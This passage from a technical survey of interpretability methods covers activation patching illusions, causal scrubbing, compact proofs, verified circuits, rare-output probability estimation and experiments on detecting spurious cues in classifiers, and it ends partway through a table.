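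The theorem only shows that such a mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues could often train one. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a flexible mapping, the accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

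Rotations were more informative. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, but it was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a rotation may partly learn the task itself. Testing on new data can also expose a bad mapping. A flexible mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. An analyst can therefore restrict the mapping and test it on new data, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

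### Patching can create the mechanism it finds

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = 2b + c

The network returns its input through c. Unit a has no connection to the output, and unit b has one but is always 0.

Suppose an analyst runs the network on x = 0 and patches in the activations from x = 1, but only along the direction that weights a and b equally. The average of a and b is 0 on the first input and 0.5 on the second, so the patch sets both units to 0.5. The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1 because the patch switches on b, which the network never uses, using information from a, which can't affect the output. The result makes it look as if this direction carried x.

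Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on the task of naming the person who receives something. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that no preference remained. Patching all the hidden units of one layer slightly strengthened the preference (an effect of −8%), but patching a single direction that DAS had found in the same layer had an effect of 47%. That effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the layer's output. A direction from another place in the model passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%.

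Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and other DAS researchers dispute that this is an illusion. They argue, among other things, that people can still use the direction to predict and control the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit example, because rotating the axes used to describe the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries x.

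A newer analysis offers a check that doesn't require settling this dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if an analyst splits a set of activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network the sum is exact:

| Patched from x = 1 into x = 0 | Change in output |
|---|---|
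| a and b, weighted equally | +1 |
| a and b, weighted oppositely | −1 |
| c | +1 |
| All three units | +1 |

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. A training objective that rewards large effects favors such parts. On movie reviews, a direction that DAS found just before the output of a small language model moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximizing the effect. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside that of any learned part. In the GPT-2 case, an effect of 47% for the part and −8% for the whole state would have been an obvious warning.

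### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually tests one claim at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from 2022, tests a complete hypothesis by making every swap that the hypothesis permits:

1. Write down which parts of the network matter and what each of them represents.
2. For a part that matters, replace its activation with the one from a random input on which it should represent the same thing.
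3. For a part that doesn't matter, use the activation from any random input.
4. Do the same for the inputs to each part, back to the start of the network, and measure how much of the performance survives.

This test detects the wrong explanation of OR. Suppose we hypothesize that h1 represents "at least one input is 1" and that h2 is irrelevant. For the input (0, 1), the analyst takes h1 from a random input with at least one 1, so h1 is 1 with probability ⅔ and 2 with probability ⅓. The analyst takes h2 from any of the four inputs, so h2 is 1 with probability ¼. The network wrongly rejects when both values are 1, which happens with probability ⅔ × ¼ = ⅙. The same is true for (1, 0) and (1, 1), while (0, 0) always gets the right decision. Overall, 87.5% of decisions stay the same. Under the correct hypothesis, that h1 is the number of 1s and h2 indicates whether both inputs are 1, all decisions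 stay the same.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers thought that some parts of the network checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and that another part checked whether any parenthesis closed before it had opened. They scored this explanation on a scale where 100% is the network's original performance and 0% is its performance with the outputs shuffled. The explanation scored 88% when it specified how the network makes the first check, 84% when it specified how it makes the second, and 72% when it specified both. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so they can fail in more ways.

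The researchers also studied induction, in which a language model predicts that a repeated word will be followed by whatever followed it the first time. A simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35% of the performance. After they revised the account to allow information to flow along several more paths, it recovered 86%.

Causal scrubbing can still accept an incomplete hypothesis. If one part of a network applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it, leaving out the second part can make the rule seem more important than it is. The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If x1 always equals x2, it can't determine whether a unit detects x1 or x2.

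Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it had mainly contributed negative results, which helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. A commenter replied that the method had confirmed several explanations of very small networks, including one of how a network does modular arithmetic.

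All these tests run the network on a sample of inputs, so their results have the usual limits of sampling. A circuit that matches the network on 1,000 random inputs could still fail on 0.3% of all inputs, because about 5% of such samples would contain no failures at that rate. Most circuit explanations therefore combine structural evidence about the mechanism with inductive evidence that the mechanism accounts for the behaviour.

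### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter standard is to use the explanation in a proof that covers every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that establish a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

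The network has 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

Shorter proofs use the mechanism. The network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number that gets most of its attention. One proof uses the fact that the output is the sum of a few separate paths, so if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them. Still shorter proofs also use the pattern of attention and assume the worst possible value for every part left unexplained.

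| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 70.2% | 2 million |

Here, a mistaken explanation makes the guarantee weak but not false, so the guaranteed figure partly measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

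The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose one part of a network adds 1 to the score on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the rest, and another part does the opposite. The errors always cancel, but a proof that bounds each part separately can only guarantee that their total is at least −2. In one of Gross and colleagues' proofs, a crude bound on such errors reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, while a more careful one kept it at 63%. They suspect that large networks often have no short explanation of why errors cancel, and suggest estimating typical errors instead of proving worst-case bounds. ARC's mechanistic estimators follow this approach.

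The networks were also very simple, with one attention layer and no layers of ordinary units. Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) still recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any method, because they measure accuracy and simplicity.

### Circuits with a guarantee

In 2026, researchers began using verifiers to find circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, as the deletion algorithm does for sufficient sets. After each removal, they connect the circuit and the original network to the same input and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The check covers every input within a small distance of some chosen images.

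For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the outputs only on sampled inputs, then tested whether the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The circuits consist of units for MNIST and of larger components, called filters, for the other datasets. One of these, TaxiNet, contains images from a taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that passed | Verified circuits that passed | Average size: sampled / verified | Average time: sampled / verified |
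|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The verified circuits pass by construction, so the low figures for sampling and the small difference in size matter more. A few extra parts were usually enough to make a circuit reliable, but sampling did not reveal that they were missing.

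The results in the table come from setting all the removed parts to zero. Hadad and colleagues also required circuits to keep working when the removed parts take any values the network could give them within the region. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting removed parts to zero met this requirement, as did between 33% and 63% of those found by setting removed parts to their averages.

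They also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal, using a network that combines six components with XOR:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | 1 if x1 and x2 differ, otherwise 0 |
| v6 | 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network returns x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also returns x2, and removing any one component breaks it. But it isn't minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Their combined requirement for inputs and removed parts has this property under certain conditions, and a single pass of deletion then finds a circuit that breaks if any component or group of components is removed.

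But a proof doesn't make the circuit unique. In the six-component network, {v2, v4} is also minimal and also returns x2 on every input. One circuit reads x2 directly, while the other computes it from x1 and whether the two inputs differ.

The guarantees also cover only small changes to the chosen images, and, as with other uses of verifiers, they are hard to obtain for large networks.

### When the weights reveal nothing

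Better verifiers might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means rewriting a program so that, if two programs have the same size and always give the same output, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of them the rewritten version came from. Large networks, like AND and SUM, could reach the same decisions in different ways. If someone obfuscated one of two such circuits into a program that returned only "accept" or "reject", even a complete copy of the code wouldn't reveal which circuit it came from.

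ARC's Mike Winer applies this to neural networks, arguing that if somebody can hide a network's algorithm in its weights this way, the usual methods of mechanistic analysis are hopeless in the worst case. That is a reason not to expect a method that works on every possible network, but it doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything. Researchers have read a curve detector's weights well enough to rebuild it by hand, so at least some trained weights aren't obfuscated.

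The obfuscation argument is one reason ARC wants to build its explanations during training. An algorithm could then record each structure as it enters the weights, before anything can hide it. The record might be a short program that would produce the network. For AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, the program would need only the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, which in principle determine all of the weights. But running it would mean repeating the training, so ARC imagines adding longer programs that run faster. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand how these programs relate to watching the training. The approach also needs access to the training process, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier doesn't have.

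### Useful without being unique

One reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't the only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A physicist can use either to calculate an orbit without first deciding which is true.

Whether this reply works depends on what the explanation is for. Either minimal circuit is enough to explain how the six-component network responds to its inputs. A proof that v1 matches the network on every input shows that x1 can't affect the output, and finding other circuits wouldn't change that. If v1 had matched only on a sample, the conclusion would hold only for similar inputs.

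The reply fails if someone wants to edit the network. If {v2, v4} were the whole mechanism, removing v1 would change nothing, but the network would then return 0 for every input. If v1 alone were the whole mechanism, removing v2 would change nothing, but the network would then return 1 whenever x1 and x2 differed. Both circuits match the network on every input, yet each leads to a wrong prediction about a simple edit. An engineer who plans to remove a bias by suppressing part of a classifier therefore needs to test the explanation on edits as well as on inputs.

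A useful explanation should also predict more than people could work out without it. Shlegeris recommends judging methods for examining the inside of networks by how well they perform on practical tasks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on language models in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They gave AI agents tools that read a model's activations and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

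## Inputs too rare to appear in a sample

Some of the behaviour that people most want to predict never occurs during testing. Suppose a classifier should reject every application of a certain kind, and it rejects all 1,000 that an analyst tries. It may still accept one that the analyst didn't try.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to care about inputs too rare to appear in a sample. A system may handle far more inputs in use than in testing, so an error with a probability of one in ten million will happen about 100 times in a billion runs. The inputs may also change, especially if someone is looking for ones that cause the error.

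### What a sample without acceptances can show

If a classifier accepts a share p of inputs, the probability that m random inputs include no acceptances is (1 − p)^m, or roughly e^(−pm). This falls to 5% when pm is about 3. If m runs produce no acceptances, the 95% upper confidence limit on the acceptance rate is therefore about 3/m. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes about three billion runs.

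There is no lower limit. The 1,000 rejected applications fit an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, one in a trillion or zero.

The sample average is also a poor estimate of a very small rate. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/m, while guessing zero without running the classifier gives a squared error of p², which is smaller when p is below about 1/m. For example, if p is one in 100,000 and m is 1,000, 99% of samples contain no acceptances and give an estimate of zero. The other 1% give an estimate at least 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error of the sample average is therefore about ten times p, compared with p for guessing zero.

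Guessing zero is useless in practice because it gives the same answer for a safe classifier and a dangerous one. But it sets a minimum standard for any method of estimating rare events.

### Multiplying small probabilities

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC gives an example of how knowing a classifier's structure can help. Suppose a classifier accepts only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the acceptance rate is 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18). Finding one accepted input by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, a million for each.

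Three million samples give only a rough estimate, since a million inputs contain one case of each condition on average. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million samples per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^18.

The saving depends on independence, which the samples can't establish. Suppose one in 1,000 inputs that meet the first condition also meets the other two. The true acceptance rate is then 10^(−9), a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would contain only about three inputs that meet the first condition, and probably none that meet all three. The analyst has to establish independence by examining the network's structure and how the inputs arise.

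### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues at ARC estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of the activations in each layer.

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each unit varies and how far pairs of units vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

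1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Wu and colleagues use independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, so every other cumulant is 0.
2. Carry the cumulants through the weights. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar exact rules apply to the higher orders.
3. Carry them through the activation function, such as ReLU. A Hermite expansion rewrites the function as a sum of polynomials, and its first few terms give the best fit for normal inputs with the unit's mean and variance.
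4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the mean of the final output.

The analyst chooses the highest order, K, to track. A higher K usually makes the estimate more accurate but needs more computation. For example, 256 units form about 33,000 pairs and 2.8 million triples.

The hidden layer of AND, OR and SUM is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose x1 and x2 are now independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Before ReLU, the two hidden units have the values z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1. Their means are 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) is

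μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 is below t, and φ(t) is the height of its bell curve at t. With σ = √2, the formula gives 0.56 for h1 and 0.20 for h2. The average scores are therefore 0.20 for AND, 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36 for OR and 0.28 for SUM. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to estimate AND's average with a standard error of 0.005.

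These averages are exact apart from rounding, because a sum of independent normal quantities is itself normal. Another hidden layer would also need the covariance of h1 and h2, which is where the Hermite expansion comes in:

Cov(h1, h2) = a1·b1·c + a2·b2·c²/2 + a3·b3·c³/6 + …

Here c, the covariance of z1 and z2, is 2, and the a's and b's are the Hermite coefficients of ReLU for the two units. The first coefficient is the probability that the unit is on, 0.5 for h1 and 0.24 for h2, so the first term is 0.5 × 0.24 × 2 = 0.24. The second term adds 0.12, which brings the total to 0.36, compared with a true covariance of 0.37 between h1 and h2.

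The first term alone is a poor approximation because both units have the same weights. In a wide network with random weights, the covariance between two units is typically around 1/√n, where n is the number of units in each layer. With 256 units per layer, that is about 1/16, and its square is about 1/256, so the later terms soon stop mattering. A unit's variance doesn't shrink like this, so Wu and colleagues calculate the variances separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

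### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights, running each network about 17 billion times to find the true averages. At a width of 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling using the same amount of compute, which means a typical error about 30 times lower. With 4 hidden layers, the mean squared error was 10 to 100 times lower. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order they tried.

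Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high precision, the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments suggest that ReLU behaves similarly. The method should therefore outperform sampling again on an 8-layer network if the network is wide enough. But they expect the method's squared error to grow like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

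The rare-event experiments used networks with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is an acceptance rate. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, ordinary sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the acceptance rate is below about 1 in 5,700. At rates 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Guessing zero has a relative error of 100%, and the sample average would have one of about 1,000%.

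Sampling does better here if the analyst keeps the scores instead of only the decisions. Wu and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to the sampled values just before the threshold and calculated how often it would exceed 3. This estimate was more accurate than guessing zero, and including the third cumulant of the sampled values improved it further. The limit of 3/m therefore applies to an analyst who sees only decisions, or who assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than both extrapolations until the rates were nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. At the lowest rates, no method did much better than guessing zero.

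### Why trained networks are harder

The strong results depend on random weights. A wide layer with random weights sums many small, weakly related contributions, so the totals are nearly normal. Training can create the kind of relation that the method leaves out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific higher-order cumulants may matter much more after training, and suggests that an explanation built up during training could be used to choose which ones the estimator tracks.

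ARC has no comparable result for trained networks. Even when training changes only the output weights, ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. An experiment by Wu and colleagues may show the same problem. They trained a small network to imitate a random one by adjusting its weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

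Another limit is that the inputs follow a normal distribution, which has a simple formula, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of loan applications or photographs. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's software spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it runs inefficiently, so it often does worse than sampling when measured by running time, although it still does better with 2 hidden layers. ARC expects better software to close most of this gap.

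ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on the method, starting with random networks of width 256 and 8 hidden layers. Contestants may use any approach, including sampling. ARC wrote in the announcement that estimation from the weights is challenging for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

### Rare outputs of trained language models

Researchers have estimated the probabilities of rare events in trained networks, but their methods still run the network on samples. Wu and Hilton used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or unconnected English words, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token first. For each model and kind of input, they measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and chose 256 tokens with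 probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose each of AND's two inputs is 1 with a probability of only 1/1,000, so AND accepts one pair in a million. If an analyst instead draws each input as 1 half the time, AND accepts about a quarter of the pairs, and each acceptance counts as (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 instead of 1. The average is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million. With 400 runs, the typical error is about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 130 million runs to be as precise.

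For AND, the right way to change the distribution is obvious. For language models, Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raised the target's score. One version of their method changed the frequency of each input token separately and did best on the smaller models. Another changed the text one token at a time, which let it find useful combinations of tokens, and did best on the larger models.

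They also tried extrapolating from activations. Their main method of this type splits each run's activations, taken just before the final scores, into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. This result is a weak test of the structural approach because the method uses only the last layer's activations, not how the network computed them.

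Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, a weakness that these tests didn't expose. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But someone who knows what the network computes can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that output as 2^(−256).

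Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the search often fails there too. For the rarest tokens, both importance sampling methods frequently returned estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that recombining activations overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent.

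Their own method fits a distribution to the final activations and approaches the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the simulated activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take them back past that stage's cutoff. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, the estimated probability after six stages is one in a million.

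These estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, the new method did best on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the 2-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, as they might be in a safety check, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

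The new method is slower than recombination, and some of the activations it simulates may not correspond to any possible text. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. When the probability is one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four cases, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu also caution that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern, much larger models.

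Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in a model's answers. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that changes a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would give them. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, but it estimates the risk for a single prompt and doesn't identify which prompts are dangerous.

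### From how often to why

An acceptance rate doesn't explain why a classifier accepted a particular input. For example, AND and SUM always have the same acceptance rate when the inputs are 0 or 1, even though their circuits differ.

A rare mechanism can also go unnoticed because it produces a common result. Suppose a bank's classifier accepts 5% of applications because of income, and a further one in a million because three internal features are active together. The total acceptance rate is 5.0001%, and only about one acceptance in 50,000 comes from the second mechanism. Even a perfect estimate of the total would reveal almost nothing about that mechanism. To explain a particular acceptance, the analyst has to check whether the three features were active on that application and whether switching one off would reverse the decision.

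A sufficient set of input values guarantees acceptance, so the acceptance rate is at least the probability that those values occur together. For OR on (1, 1), x1 = 1 is sufficient, so the rate is at least 50% when inputs are uniformly random. The true rate is 75%, because x2 = 1 is also sufficient. The bound is useful when the set is small, but for a set of 180 pixels it would usually be too close to zero to be informative.

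Importance sampling can also help explain the event, since it produces actual inputs that cause it. An analyst can apply any of the usual explanation methods to these inputs, but will learn only about the mechanisms that the search happened to find.

A mechanistic estimate could cover mechanisms that no search has triggered, if it kept a separate figure for each. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a network in which three units each check a different detail of the input, and something bad happens if all three are active. An estimator could detect this mechanism from the weights and calculate how likely the combination is, even if nobody could produce an input that caused it. The estimator's description of the mechanism would also make it possible to identify the mechanism if such an input arrived. Cumulant propagation doesn't yet provide this, because it tracks averages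 over all inputs and doesn't divide the final figure among mechanisms.

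## Finding a known fault in a classifier

Explanations are hard to check because nobody can look up the true reason for a trained network's decision. Researchers therefore give a classifier a known fault by training it on data in which an irrelevant cue, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray, predicts the right answer. Then they see whether an explanation reveals that the classifier relies on the cue.

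### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that fits a linear formula to a classifier's scores on altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

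Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered the same questions again.

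| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but this was an easy test. The two mistakes were a strong hint, and almost half the students thought of snow without any explanation. The test also had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their minds just because they looked at the photographs twice.

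A larger study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), with 1,150 online participants, included a wolf-and-husky test and comparison groups. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps, unrelated to the classifier, of the visually striking parts of each image. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers, so having something extra to look at doesn't help by itself.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism relied partly on authors' names and message headers. It correctly classified 94% of posts from the same collection but only 57% of web pages on the same subjects. Online workers without machine learning expertise read LIME's explanations and marked words for deletion. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes altogether, the retrained classifiers did much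 better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Word lists suit this task because anyone can see that an author's name has nothing to do with the subject of a post.

### Cues planted in X-rays and dog photographs

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three cues in images of hands, knees and dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. The tag, for example, marked X-rays of hands from children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a classifier as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

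They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Attribution maps** from four methods that use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- **TCAV**, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It represents the concept as a direction in the network's activations, so it draws on internal evidence.
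- **Influence functions**, which rank the training examples by their effect on a decision.

Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on a cue can explain its decision on an image that contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

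| Method | Hands, tag: faulty / normal classifier | Dogs, tag: faulty / normal classifier | Blur, faulty classifier: hands / dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.13 / 0.35 |

The maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, and often when it didn't. With the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal classifier's maps matched the ideal slightly better than the faulty one's. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. None of the maps showed the blur well, even though the comparison assumed the user knew where to look.

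TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms. But its results depend on the concept direction, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a direction can separate the example images accurately while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept. When the classifier was faulty, influence functions placed more images with the cue near the top of the ranking, provided that the user chose to explain an image with the cue.

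Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may explain only images without it, and no attribution map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same problem with a patch planted in training photographs. Grad-CAM, another attribution method, couldn't reveal the patch when applied to a misclassified photograph that lacked it. The paper instead looks for important pixels in the training images.

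Adebayo and colleagues found that, on images without the tag, the maps of faulty and normal classifiers were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. This difference does little to help an engineer who has only the faulty classifier and doesn't know what a normal map would look like. With TCAV, a statistical test showed no difference between the two classifiers' rankings of ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

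These experiments didn't test LIME or Shapley values, so the figures apply only to gradient-based attribution.

### What people conclude from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

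| Explanation | Not told: normal / faulty classifier | Told: normal / faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who hadn't been told about the cues. That may be slightly too harsh, since SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty classifier's rating by a point in this group. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and an engineer who feels neutral about a faulty medical classifier may still deploy it.

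People can also see a cue and not object to it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, with a simulated AI's judgement of whether each situation was dangerous. Each explanation was a set of five other images that supposedly activated the AI similarly. If all five had the same background as the original photograph, the AI was presumably using the background, which is irrelevant to the danger.

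Participants gave the AI an average rating of 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Forty showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred varied ones, although an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the AI wouldn't cope with other images. They did care about relevant features, giving an average rating of 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. However, Müller and Klausing asked them to rate the AI's performance, not whether it used the background, so some people may have noticed the pattern without thinking it important.

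### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested in *Sparse Feature Circuits* whether people can find and remove a fault by inspecting internal features. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't show whether the classifier was supposed to learn profession or gender.

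On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4%. It therefore correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses.

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into internal features, to find the features with the largest effects on the classifier's answers.
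2. Inspect the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biased data without those features.

The circuit contained 67 internal features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these promoted words associated with women.

| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
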